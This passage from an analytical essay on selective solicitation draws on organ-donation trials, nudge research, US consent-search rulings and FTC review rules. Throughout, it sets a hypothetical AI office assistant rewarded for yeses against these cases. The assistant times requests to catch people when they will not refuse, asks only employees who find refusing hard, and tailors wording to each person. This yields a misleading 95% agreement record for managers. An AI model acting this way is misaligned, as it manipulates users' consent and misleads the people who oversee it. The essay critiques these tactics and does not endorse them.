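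The ACRE trial removed that problem by randomly assigning 201 families in British intensive care units to either a request from the clinical team alone or a joint request with a transplant coordinator. Consent was given by 62 of 101 families when the clinical team asked alone and by 57 of 100 when the request was joint. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Among the 140 approaches that followed the protocol, joint requests had a slightly higher consent rate, 67% against 60%, but this difference could also be due to chance. Even so, with random assignment, the trial found nothing close to the gap in the Texas figures.

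Timing could still help an asker who can read people. These studies mostly tested one rule for all families. If some families prefer an early conversation and others need time, a fixed rule might help as many as it harms and show no effect on average. An asker who judged each family correctly would then do better than one who always asked early or always waited.

Organ donation nurses in Chile try to make that judgement. *Reading the family* (Avilés, Molina Pérez and Mahat-Shamir, 2024) describes how the nurses assess relatives' emotions, sometimes through reports from other staff, before deciding when to speak. One nurse described sensing "just the right moment to ask". In one case the researchers observed, the parents of a young man were in shock at the news of his death, so the coordinator told another relative that they would need to talk again when the parents felt calmer. At the same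 hospital, coordinators got to know families from the start of the patient's stay, introducing themselves only as nurses. Many families were grateful for their care, but some had not realised why the nurses were there. The researchers watched six approaches to families, three of which led to a donation, so the study cannot show whether the nurses' judgement raises consent.

There is some evidence that badly timed requests lead to refusals people later regret. Simpkin and colleagues cite interviews in which about a third of relatives who had refused said they would not make the same decision again, whereas few of those who had consented regretted it. The thesis *COMmunication with Families regarding ORgan and Tissue Donation after Death* reports that 97% of the relatives interviewed three months later in the Australian project said their decision had endured, though the interviews covered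 well under half of the cases. A hospital that looks for a better moment may therefore give families a fairer chance to decide. But its staff also want organs for patients who may die without them, and Simpkin and colleagues leave open the question of when fine-tuning a request becomes coercion.

### Timing that helps and timing that exploits

In behavioural economics and consumer law, *timing manipulation* means making an offer or request when a person's judgement or resistance is weakest. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), warned that companies with enough data about individual customers would be able and tempted to aim advertising at such moments. For example, a bakery's app could send a discount to someone trying to give up sweets at the hour when they usually give in. Calo's argument does not show how much such timing raises sales.

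Economists have also used timing to help people do what they say they want to do. In *Save More Tomorrow*, Thaler and Benartzi (2001) designed a retirement plan for employees who want to save more but keep putting it off. Employees agree well in advance to save part of each future pay rise. Committing to a sacrifice is easier when it is months away, and because the deduction begins with a rise, their take-home pay need not fall. Contributions keep increasing until they reach a set maximum or the employee opts out, which is possible at any time.

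A manufacturing company first tried the plan in 1998. A consultant met 286 employees, and 79 (28%) accepted his advice to save more straight away. He offered the plan to the other 207 about three months before their next pay rise, and 162 (78%) joined. Their savings rose from 3.5% of pay to 11.6% in 28 months, and 80% were still in the plan after the third pay rise. The company did not assign employees to the plan at random, so some of those who joined might have saved more anyway. But all 207 had just turned down an immediate increase, so many of those who joined probably did so because the plan delayed it.

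*Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2011) reports a randomised trial on a similar problem in western Kenya. A small amount of fertiliser gave farmers an estimated annual return of 52% to 85%, yet few bought it. In an earlier project, nearly 98% of participating farmers said they planned to use fertiliser the next season, but only 36% of them did. Many had spent the money by the time the crop needed it.

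A field officer visited farmers just after the harvest, when they could afford fertiliser, and offered it at full price with free delivery. The farmers had to decide during the visit and could pay in cash or maize. The offer raised fertiliser use by between 47% and 70%. Other farmers were offered free delivery later, when it was time to apply fertiliser, and some of these also got a 50% discount. Even with the discount, the later offer had a smaller effect than the early one at full price.

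Both schemes look like timing manipulation. Save More Tomorrow works partly because people give too little weight to future costs, and its designers count on inertia to keep them enrolled. The fertiliser officer came when farmers had cash and asked them to decide on the spot, as a pushy salesman might. So unless these schemes are objectionable too, using a predictable weakness cannot be what makes the timing of a request objectionable.

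A more promising difference is whose aim the timing serves, though aims are often mixed. Save More Tomorrow helps employees pay for their own retirement, and the fertiliser offer raised farmers' incomes, while the bakery's discount sells cakes to someone who is trying not to eat them. But the manufacturing company also had its own reason to want workers to save more, because American rules limited what its executives could put into the plan while lower-paid staff saved so little. And a family that agrees to organ donation mainly helps strangers. It would be strange to condemn a well-timed request just because the asker or somebody else also gains from it.

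The asker's aim matters more when the best moment for getting a yes is not the best moment for making the decision. A hospital coordinator might wait for grieving parents to calm down because calm parents can understand the question, or because they are more likely to agree. These reasons lead to different actions when the coordinator expects a particular couple to refuse once they have had time to think. A coordinator who wants the parents to decide well still waits and then asks, while one who only wants a yes asks sooner or not at all. A selective solicitor always does the latter, because its rule depends only on the predicted answer.

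Another possible difference is whether the yes lasts. If Carla agrees on her one good day and would refuse for most of the following month, her yes looks like a product of the timing. A lasting yes is reassuring, but sometimes it only seems to last because of inertia. Most members of Save More Tomorrow stayed in, which could mean that they were content or only that leaving took some effort. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied 21 retirement plans in which contributions rose automatically unless employees opted out. Only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, and only 29% the third. These employees had never had to say yes, so the figures do not contradict the results of Save More Tomorrow, but they show that inertia is weaker than the programme's designers supposed. People who stay in a plan may therefore be a little more content than a sceptic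 would assume.

The fertiliser trial shows why lasting willingness is not strictly necessary. *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, a summary from the anti-poverty research centre J-PAL, reports that farmers who took part did not use more fertiliser in later seasons, when nobody made the offer. Many of them would probably also have refused to buy a few months after saying yes, because by then they would have preferred to spend the money on something else. Yet it would be odd to say that the field officer took advantage of them, because they had wanted to avoid that later refusal.

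This is known because the trial tested what farmers thought of the timing. Before the harvest, the officer asked a separate group of 208 farmers when they would like the visit. A farmer who was sure of keeping the money until planting time had reason to choose a late visit, since the money could earn something in the meantime. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2009) report that many farmers nevertheless chose arrangements that led them to buy in advance. These farmers knew roughly how the timing would affect them.

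The best of the three tests therefore seems to be whether the person would endorse the timing if told about it. The asker's aim and the durability of the yes are mainly evidence of whether they would. An employer can explain to employees why Save More Tomorrow begins with a pay rise, and many will like it better for that. The bakery could hardly tell its customer, "We wrote to you now because this is when you usually give in". The test also allows for differences between people, since someone who has no wish to give up sweets may be delighted to hear from the bakery at that hour.

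For Ben, who would let the assistant read his mail only if it asked late on Thursday, the answer is uncertain. Perhaps the backlog reminds him of the trouble bad scheduling causes, so he understands the offer best on Thursday and might be glad the assistant waited. Or perhaps he is too busy to think about who will read his mail, like the testers after their fiftieth request, and would be annoyed to learn why the message came when it did. The assistant predicts a yes in both cases. It could find out which is true by telling him that it chose Thursday because it expected him to refuse at any other time, and then asking whether his yes still stands. It could also wait before opening the mailbox, to give him time to reconsider. But an assistant rewarded for yeses has no reason to do either, because each gives Ben another chance to say no.

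## Choosing whom to ask and whom to pass over

An asker who expects a no from one person can wait for a better day or ask somebody else. The benefit of asking somebody else depends on whose agreement counts. Where any one of several people can give permission, the asker only needs to find the most willing. In a referendum, a majority of those who vote decides for everyone, so it helps to pick a date when supporters will turn out. In the office, each employee decides only about their own mailbox, but the choice of whom to ask can still give the manager a badly wrong idea of what the staff want.

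### When one yes is enough

Suppose five employees share a team mailbox, and any one of them can let the assistant read it. Each has a 30% chance of being willing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, while the chance that all five are willing is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. An assistant with good forecasts can send one request to a willing employee, and the other four may never learn about it.

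American courts have considered a version of this in cases about police searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police normally need a warrant to search a home unless an occupant consents. When people live together, one occupant's consent is usually enough. In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), police arrested a man outside his house, put him in a squad car and, without asking him, got permission to search from a woman who lived with him. The Supreme Court ruled that her consent was enough.

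In the Supreme Court case *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), the man who would refuse was harder to overlook. Janet Randolph had recently returned to the family home after several weeks away. In July 2001 she complained to the police that her husband, Scott, had taken their son after a quarrel. She told the officers who came that Scott used cocaine and that the house contained evidence of it. A sergeant asked Scott for permission to search and, when he refused, asked Janet. She agreed and led the sergeant to a bedroom, where he found a piece of drinking straw with powder on it. The police later got a warrant and found more evidence, and Scott was charged with possessing cocaine.

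The Court held, by five votes to three, that the search was unreasonable as far as Scott was concerned. Justice Souter, writing for the majority, relied on ordinary social expectations. People who share a home accept that any of them may let in a visitor the others dislike. But a visitor who hears one occupant say "come in" and another say "stay out" will normally leave, because neither occupant outranks the other. Souter concluded that a disputed invitation gives the police no better reason to enter than no invitation at all. All four federal appeals courts that had considered the question had ruled the opposite way.

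The ruling does not require the police to look for people who might object. Such a duty would have undercut *Matlock* and a 1990 case in which officers entered with an apparent co-tenant's permission while the suspect slept inside. Souter admitted that the line was fine. An occupant who objects at the door can block the search, while one who is nearby but not part of the conversation "loses out". He defended the line as simple to apply, but said it would hold only so long as there was no evidence that the police had removed someone from the entrance to avoid an objection.

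Souter also doubted that inviting people to refuse would change the result in many cases, because suspects often agree to a search when officers ask them. That reasoning fails for an asker that accurately predicts who would refuse and passes those people over, since asking them would nearly always produce an objection. Asking is also less of a burden for an assistant, which can message all five users of a mailbox at once, than for an officer, who needs time to find a second occupant.

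Chief Justice Roberts, in dissent, thought the majority's line was arbitrary because it protects someone who happens to be at the door but not someone napping or watching television in the next room. He wrote that it therefore protects good luck more than privacy. He would have accepted Janet's consent, because people who share a home take the risk that one of them will let the police in. He also feared that abusers would be able to keep the police out. Souter replied that officers may enter over an objection to protect someone from violence. If an assistant chose which co-tenant to ask, luck would play a smaller part than in Roberts's examples, because the assistant would tend to pass over the people most likely to object.

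Eight years later, in *Fernandez v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court had to decide what happens when the objector is absent because the police have taken him away. Los Angeles officers were looking for a robber when they heard screaming from an apartment. Roxanne Rojas opened the door with a bump on her nose and fresh blood on her shirt. When an officer asked her to step outside, Walter Fernandez appeared and told the police they had no right to come in. The officers suspected him of beating her, so they removed and arrested him. About an hour later, a detective returned, told Rojas of the arrest and got her spoken and then written consent to a search. It turned up ammunition, clothing the robber had worn and a sawn-off shotgun.

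Rojas later testified that, before she signed, officers warned her she might lose custody of her children. An officer testified that this conversation came after the search. The trial court found Rojas believable on some points and not on others, according to *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondent*, in which Verrilli, Raman and colleagues argued for upholding the search. The court accepted that she felt as much pressure as anyone would with a police officer in the kitchen, but held that this was not coercion.

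The Supreme Court upheld the search by six votes to three. Fernandez argued that his absence should not count against him, because the police had caused it. Justice Alito, for the majority, answered that the police had an objectively good reason to remove him, and that an improper motive would not have made the removal invalid. He therefore concluded that the reservation in *Randolph* did not help Fernandez. Fernandez also argued that his objection should have stood until he withdrew it. Alito replied that a visitor would feel much freer to accept an invitation once the person shouting "stay out" had gone, and that lasting objections would create practical problems. Little lists some of these problems in *The Court narrowly limits a precedent allowing co-occupant objections*, such as whether an objection would last through a 15-year prison sentence and whether criminals could register one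 in advance.

Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, thought that *Randolph* plainly covered the case because Fernandez had objected in person, the police had time to get a warrant, and an arrest should not have cancelled his objection. EPIC's *Supreme Court Allows Warrantless Search of Home* (2014) quotes her as writing that the decision "tells the police they may dodge" the warrant requirement. Fernandez's lawyer, Jeffrey Fisher, told WNYC that it was "a body blow" to the earlier ruling. Little is less critical. He thinks the reservation in *Randolph* still applies when the police have no objectively reasonable ground for removing someone, and he expects the decision to matter little in practice, since officers with good grounds for a search can often get a warrant quickly.

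Together, the two rulings leave an officer largely free to choose whom to ask. The officer may approach the occupant who seems more willing, and need not look for the other or explain the choice. But the Court was deciding what counts as a reasonable search under the Constitution, and it gave much weight to what is practical for officers at the door. A person who is passed over can have a fair complaint even where the law offers no remedy.

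Alito's best argument for the asker is that Rojas, who said yes, had a right to decide who entered her home. Her four-year-old son had also been able to reach the shotgun. If the police had needed Fernandez's agreement too, a man who had beaten her could have overruled her. An employee may likewise have better reasons for opening the team mailbox to the assistant than a colleague has for objecting. This supports giving weight to the willing person's yes, but it does not justify keeping the request from the other four.

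### Choosing who votes

Someone who needs a majority can improve the odds by changing the proposal or by changing who votes on it. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed the first method in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their *agenda-setter model*, an official such as the head of a school board makes a single proposal, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a fixed amount called the *reversion level*.

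Suppose that the median voter wants a school budget of $10 million, and that the budget will be $7 million if the proposal fails. This voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally, so they prefer any budget between $7 million and $13 million to a rejection. A board that wants as much money as possible can propose slightly less than $13 million and win. More generally, if the median voter's ideal budget is *m* and the reversion level is a lower amount *q*, the board can get almost 2*m* − *q*. With a reversion level of $4 million, it could get almost $16 million from the same voters. They would freely approve a budget far from what they wanted because they prefer it to the alternative.

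Suppose the board can also choose the election date. The median voter wants $10 million at a general election, but $12 million at a special election in February, when mainly parents turn out. With the reversion level back at $7 million, holding the vote in February raises the most the board can get from $13 million to $17 million, without changing anyone's views on schools.

Marc Meredith examined this possibility in *The Strategic Timing of Direct Democracy* (2009), using school referendums in Wisconsin. The evidence was consistent with school boards choosing dates strategically, based on who would vote. Comparing pass rates across dates would not be enough to measure the effect of timing. If boards save their least popular proposals for the most favorable dates, proposals might pass equally often on every date even though the date affects the outcome.

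Vladimir Kogan, Stéphane Lavertu and Zachary Peskowitz examined the voters more directly in *Election Timing, Electorate Composition, and Policy Outcomes* (2018). They combined records of more than 10,000 school tax referendums with detailed data on the people who voted in each. Timing changed the electorate's partisanship and ideology, and the share of voters who belonged to powerful interest groups, but too little to affect outcomes much. The largest effect was on age. Older people were heavily overrepresented in special elections with low turnout, and the effect of this on school taxes differed between states.

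A large change in who votes can have a small effect on total support. Suppose that 40% of older voters and 56% of younger voters support a school tax. If older people make up 30% of the voters, total support is 51.2% and the tax passes. If a change of date raises their share to 45%, support falls to 48.8% and the tax fails. The date decides this vote only because it was close. The 15-point change in older people's share of the vote moved total support by only 2.4 points, because support in the two groups differed by only 16 points.

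Setting the date of a referendum gives a school board only crude control over who votes. Its opponents can still vote in February, and anyone who suspects a trick can say so publicly and urge others to turn out. An assistant that sends private requests chooses people one at a time, and those it passes over get no chance to answer. The modest effects in school referendums are therefore weak evidence about how much an assistant could achieve by choosing whom to ask.

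### When each person decides only for themselves

Suppose that 100 of the company's 1,000 employees find it hard to refuse any request, and 95% of them would agree to let the assistant read their mail. The other 900 refuse easily, and 20% of them would agree. If the assistant asked everyone, it would get 95 yeses from the first group and 180 from the second, or 275 in all. About 35% of the yeses would come from people who find refusing hard.

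The assistant instead asks only people whose forecast is above 0.8. It can tell only which group an employee belongs to, so every forecast is either 0.95 or 0.2. It sends 100 requests and gets 95 yeses, all from people who find refusing hard. The recorded agreement rate is 95%, but it would have been only 27.5% if the assistant had asked everyone. Asking at a different hour or on a different day would not change these figures.

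The exact threshold hardly matters either, because any threshold between 0.2 and 0.95 selects the same 100 people. If there is no penalty for interruptions, the formula for the asking threshold gives a value in that range whenever the penalty for a refusal is between a quarter of the reward for a yes and 19 times that reward. A developer could therefore change the penalty for refusals a great deal without changing whom the assistant asks.

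The filter has picked out the employees whose yes says least about the request. Someone who agrees to nearly everything would probably also have agreed to a worse arrangement. Such a person may even count as having steady assent, just as Ana does. Checking whether an employee gives the same answer next week would therefore not tell the two apart. (Whether the yes of someone who finds it hard to refuse is valid is a separate question.)

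A better forecast reduces the problem, because the assistant can also use it to find willing people among the 900. If it can pick out 100 of them who each have a 90% chance of agreeing, it sends 200 requests and gets 185 yeses, 51% of them from people who find refusing hard. With a perfect forecast, it would ask exactly the 275 people who would agree.

| What the assistant can tell | Requests | Yeses | Share of requests that succeed | Share of yeses from people who find refusing hard |
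|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it asks everyone | 1,000 | 275 | 27.5% | 35% |
| Who finds refusing hard | 100 | 95 | 95% | 100% |
| That, and half of the willing people among the rest | 200 | 185 | 92.5% | 51% |
| Everyone's answer | 275 | 275 | 100% | 35% |

With a perfect forecast, the mix of people is again the same as if the assistant had asked everyone. But the success rate is also the most misleading in the table, because the record contains only agreements. Better forecasting can therefore make the assistant fairer to people who find it hard to refuse, while making its record a worse guide to what the staff think.

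A new system may be more likely to make the cruder kind of forecast. If nobody has yet asked these employees about their mailboxes, the assistant has to rely on their answers to other requests, which may show their general readiness to agree more clearly than their opinion about mail. Chrome's early neural network had a similar limitation because it relied on users' past answers without data on which site was asking. The assistant could similarly mistake a habit of agreeing for an interest in better scheduling. Some people have that habit because they are easy-going and don't mind, not because they find it hard to say no.

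Selection can also change who bears the burden of agreeing. Suppose the assistant needs access to only 50 mailboxes. If it asked employees in random order until it had enough, it would send about 182 requests, and around 17 of the 50 yeses would come from people who find refusing hard. If it asked only that group, it would need about 53 requests, and all 50 yeses would come from them. Each member's chance of giving up the privacy of their mail would rise from about 17% to 50%, while everyone else's would fall from about 4% to zero.

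This choice meant that the assistant interrupted 129 fewer people, which is worth something, and everyone who gave access had agreed to it. But if the company uses the same assistant for other favours, such as swapping shifts or taking on extra training, the same few people will keep getting the requests. Volunteering in offices often works like this already, but a manager may notice that one person always gets the dull jobs. The pattern is harder to notice with an assistant because its choices are spread across messages that only the recipients see.

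People who are passed over can also lose something. In the cruder version of the example, 180 employees outside the first group would have accepted the offer and had their work scheduled better, but they never hear of it and do not appear in the record, even as refusals.

### Genuine reviews and a misleading total

Regulators have dealt with a similar record in online reviews. A business that invites only its happy customers to post reviews can collect hundreds of honest, voluntary ones and still mislead shoppers who take the average rating as a guide to what customers in general think.

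In July 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, brought a case against NextMed, a company that sold memberships in weight-loss programmes. The complaint, *In the Matter of Southern Health Solutions, Inc*, alleged that NextMed had manipulated its reviews on sites such as Trustpilot. According to the complaint, executives discussed how to post fake reviews without being caught, and the company offered customers gift cards to remove or change bad ones. Staff also allegedly sought reviews only from customers they knew to be satisfied, including people whose complaints they had resolved. Trustpilot had told the company that this was a problem.

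The FTC dealt with the fake reviews in a separate charge of false and misleading endorsements. It placed the selective requests under "unfair consumer review practices", together with the gift cards, offers of refunds for removing bad reviews, and baseless challenges to negative ones. The Commission can call a practice unfair without arguing that individual reviews are false. It has to argue that the practice causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh.

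NextMed and its two founders settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and agreed to pay $150,000. The FTC's *Decision and Order* also forbids them to seek reviews selectively from people "expected to or more likely to give positive or otherwise favorable reviews". The ban therefore covers asking people who are predicted to be happy as well as those who have already said they are. The FTC approved the final order 2–0, and the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) dates the announcement to 3 December 2025.

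The case has limited weight as a precedent because NextMed settled before any court ruled on whether selective requests are unfair, and because the FTC had combined them with worse practices in the same charge. *Accentuate the positive, don't eliminate the negative* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that this was apparently the first time the FTC had alleged in a case that selective requests for reviews can break the law. It also questions where the limit lies, using the example of a food truck owner who might ask a favourite customer for a review but not the one who hated the tacos. The FTC is unlikely to sue the owner, but the complaint does not make clear why the owner's conduct is different from NextMed's.

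The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) include an example in which a marketer asks recent buyers for private feedback, then invites only the very pleased ones to post public reviews and merely thanks the rest. This may be unfair or deceptive if it makes the posted reviews "substantially more positive" than they would otherwise have been. Inviting all recent buyers would have been acceptable, even if the marketer had said it hoped for good reviews.

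The private feedback in this example works like an assent forecast, because the marketer learns from it who will give the desired answer before making the public request. The FTC's test compares the result with what would have happened without the filter. By that standard, the food truck's one extra review probably makes no substantial difference. The office assistant's filter clearly makes a substantial difference, since it raises the apparent rate of agreement from 27.5% to 95%. The same filter would distort the record only slightly at a company where 94% of employees would have agreed anyway.

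In *Prohibited & restricted content*, Google forbids businesses on its maps to "selectively solicit positive reviews from customers". They may still ask for genuine reviews if they offer no reward and do not try to influence the rating. Google added the ban in October 2022, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Review Guidelines Updated* (2022). Yet the quiet prompts in its Chrome browser may encourage websites to be just as selective. The two cases differ because people read a restaurant's rating to learn what other diners think, whereas visitors to a website do not normally see how many people granted its request.

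That difference also limits how far the law on reviews can apply to consent. People post reviews to inform others, so a biased selection defeats the main purpose of collecting them. When employees let the assistant read their mail, their permission can serve its purpose even if nobody counts the yeses. If the company kept no total, an objection based on misleading records would be weak, but the requests would still go mainly to people who find it hard to refuse.

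But companies do keep totals, and people act on them. A manager who learns that 95% of employees agreed might turn on mailbox reading for everyone and let them opt out, though about 725 of the 1,000 would have refused if the assistant had asked them. The assistant's vendor might quote the same figure to other companies, whose managers would be even less likely to find out how it arose. As with reviews, the harm then reaches people who weren't part of the original exchange.

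The FTC's guidance on testimonials describes a similar problem. In one example, a diet programme truthfully advertises that people who stay for six months typically lose 35 pounds, but only a fifth of those who start stay that long. The FTC considers this inadequate because readers still don't know what people who join can generally expect. "95% of the employees we asked agreed" is misleading in the same way if the reader does not know how the assistant chose them. The assistant could avoid interrupting the other 900 employees without misleading the manager if it reported that it asked only the 100 it expected to agree.

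Even with that explanation, the manager would learn little about the other 900. Suppose the manager knows that the threshold was 0.8 and that the forecasts are right on average. Each of the 900 then has at most an 80% chance of agreeing, so the expected number of yeses from the whole staff could be anywhere from 95 to 815. A log of the requests the assistant decided not to make, with its forecast for each, would narrow that range.

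A high success rate mainly shows that the assistant is good at predicting yeses. If its forecasts were perfect, all its requests would succeed whether 50 employees were willing or 950. The manager could still count the yeses to find out how many mailboxes the assistant may read. To learn how popular the arrangement is, the manager would need answers from people the assistant did not pick for their likely agreement.

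## Choosing the wording and form of the request

After choosing whom to ask and when, the assistant still has to word the request. It could ask "May I read your mail?" or "May I use your mail to plan your week around your deadlines?" Both are requests for the same access, but some employees would agree to one and refuse the other.

### Every choice has a design

Behavioural economists use the term *choice architecture* for the options, defaults and wording a person faces when choosing. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the idea popular in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, quotes their definition of a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture that "alters people's behaviour in a predictable way" without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. Their best-known example is a cafeteria, where the manager has to put the fruit and the chocolate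 cake somewhere, and any arrangement affects what people choose. Customers tend to take whatever is in front, so Thaler and Sunstein suggest putting the fruit there.

The same is true of a form, where a box has to start either ticked or empty. Its starting position is the *default*, the result if the person does nothing. Defaults tend to have larger effects than other nudges, but the office assistant can't make much use of them because it acts only on a yes, so ignoring its message counts as refusing. If the "yes" box were already ticked, ignoring the message would count as agreeing, and the assistant could no longer tell employees who agreed from those who didn't look.

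The asker can still choose the wording of the request. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. They told one group that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

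If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently with the other wording, even though Tversky and Kahneman did not lie to either group. But the students had no stake in the answer and had probably never thought about the question, so an employee with firm views about private mail is likely to be harder to sway.

### How large the effects are in practice

Several governments have set up "nudge units", teams that test small changes to official letters, emails and forms. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) obtained the results of every trial by two such units in the United States and compared the suitable ones with trials from academic journals. Both sets excluded trials of financial incentives and changes to default options.

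| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | 505,337 | over 23 million |
| Take-up without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase from a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |

Much of the gap comes from which trials get published. A typical academic trial was so small that it could reliably detect only effects of about 6.3 percentage points or more. If researchers mainly publish trials with significant results, the published effects will be too large on average. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academics wrote up and published only about one in ten of the trials without a significant result. Correcting for this cut the academic average to 3.2 points. In the working paper, they argued that publication bias could explain the whole gap, but in the 2022 version they put its share at about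 70% and attributed most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudge used. For example, academics more often dealt with people face to face, while the units mostly sent letters and emails.

A single unusual study also raises the academic average from 6.4 points to 8.7. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, points to this experiment, in which shoppers learned that organic bananas cost the same as ordinary ones, and the organic share of sales rose from 25% to 76%. The researchers did not randomly assign shoppers to the two conditions.

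An increase of 1.4 percentage points would give the office assistant 14 more yeses if it asked all 1,000 employees, with almost no extra effort. That is worth having, but the assistant can raise its success rate far more by choosing whom to ask.

A reanalysis of a larger set of studies suggests that the average effect is smaller still. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from 212 publications and found that nudges had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. After they corrected for missing studies, the average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. The corrected average was 0.00 for nudges that change the information people receive, including rewording. It was 0.12 for nudges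 that change the structure of the choice, including defaults, but the data were inconclusive about whether the true average was zero.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero average depends on the correction's assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the observed effects are positive, and the assumption implies that many other nudges backfired but nobody published the results. The same data would appear if most nudges did very little, a few worked well and hardly any backfired. Using only the positive results, Replication Index estimates that 72% of the significant ones would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly.

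That is good evidence that some nudges work, but weaker evidence about nudges in general, because an analysis restricted to positive results leaves out any that backfired. Maier and colleagues found signs that effects vary and accept that some nudges may work. Data Colada goes further and considers the averages meaningless because the studies are too different to combine.

Newer reviews still find small average effects after correction. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, pooled 269 meta-analyses covering nudges, incentives and training. The average effect was 0.17 standard deviations before correction and 0.06 after, again with a lot of unexplained variation. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) made a similar correction and reached the conclusion in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively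 mitigate climate change*.

For a selective solicitor, the variation in nudge effects matters more than the average. Replication Index calculates that the model used by Maier and colleagues implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between true effects. If those effects are normally distributed around an average of 0.04, about 30% of nudges would raise the outcome by more than 0.2 and about 21% would lower it by that much. An asker who could predict which nudges would help would do much better than the average suggests, but researchers can't yet do this reliably, according to a review by Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues. The figures also describe differences between studies, which are only indirect evidence that two people in the same office would respond differently to the same sentence.

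### A different wording for each person

An asker who chooses the wording for each person can get more yeses even if all the wordings work equally well on average. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 employees would agree to either of two messages, 100 would agree only to the first, 100 only to the second, and 500 to neither. Sending either message to everyone would get 400 yeses, so a trial comparing the two would find no difference. An assistant that knew which message suited each employee would get 500.

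The gain shrinks quickly when forecasts are imperfect. If the assistant picked the right message for 60% of the 200 employees whose answer depends on the wording, it would get 420 yeses, only 20 more than with one message for everyone. A small gain from tailoring can therefore mean that few people are sensitive to the wording, or that the system is bad at matching wordings to people. Better forecasts would help only in the second case.

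Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, coined the word *hypernudge* for choice architecture that a computer keeps adjusting to the individual. Yeung contrasts Google Maps with a speed hump, which is the same for every driver and slows down ambulances too. Google Maps suggests a route to an individual driver and, if the driver ignores it, works out another from the car's position and the traffic. Neither forces the driver to comply. A hypernudge adapts to the person's behaviour and to trends in the whole population, and it collects data that its designer can use elsewhere. A company like Facebook can apply one to millions of people at once.

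Yeung calls these techniques "extremely powerful and potent", but the essay makes an argument about legitimacy and doesn't measure their effects. The best evidence on tailored wording now comes from trials in which AI models try to persuade people, and most of it suggests that tailoring makes messages slightly more persuasive.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that giving models information about the person they were talking to increased their persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method of personalising added more than one point in any of the studies. Much of the persuasion was associated with including more factual claims in the conversation.

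*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. In both, messages personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, perhaps because readers felt the appeal was meant for somebody else. An asker that predicts people poorly may therefore get fewer yeses if it tailors its requests.

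Other trials have also had mixed results. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it knew its opponent's demographics, but it also cites large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic message. In conversations about giving to charity, changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected how much people trusted it but did not consistently affect what they gave. How warmly people receive a wording may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will agree to the request.

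Most of these trials only weakly test what the office assistant could do, because they measure changes of opinion or donations rather than permission, and they often tailor messages to broad traits such as age or political party. The assistant could instead learn from each employee's earlier answers. In Wu and colleagues' study, people's earlier answers were a better guide than demographics. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies use generic messages and single encounters, so it is unclear how well tailoring works over months of contact with the same person.

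Cost is unlikely to prevent tailoring. Few companies would pay someone to write 1,000 versions of a routine request, but a language model can write them in minutes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that, in experiments, AI-written content can be as effective as human writing. Even a gain of half a point may therefore be worth pursuing.

### Where selective solicitation departs from nudging

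Selective solicitation uses choice architecture because the asker chooses the wording of the request. But it differs in several ways from other examples of choice architecture, such as arranging a cafeteria counter or writing an official letter.

| | Ordinary choice architecture | Selective solicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Usually the same for everyone | Can be different for each person |
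| Openness to inspection | Anyone facing the choice can see how it is arranged | Each person sees one message, without the forecast or the versions the system rejected |
| Whose interest it serves | The chooser's, as Thaler and Sunstein intend, though sellers use it too | The asker's, and sometimes also the person's |
| People likely to refuse | They still face the choice | They receive no request |

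These cases differ only in degree in their wording and in whose interests they serve. Nudge units personalise some of their letters, and supermarkets arrange their shelves to sell more. An office assistant that improves people's schedules helps them as well as itself.

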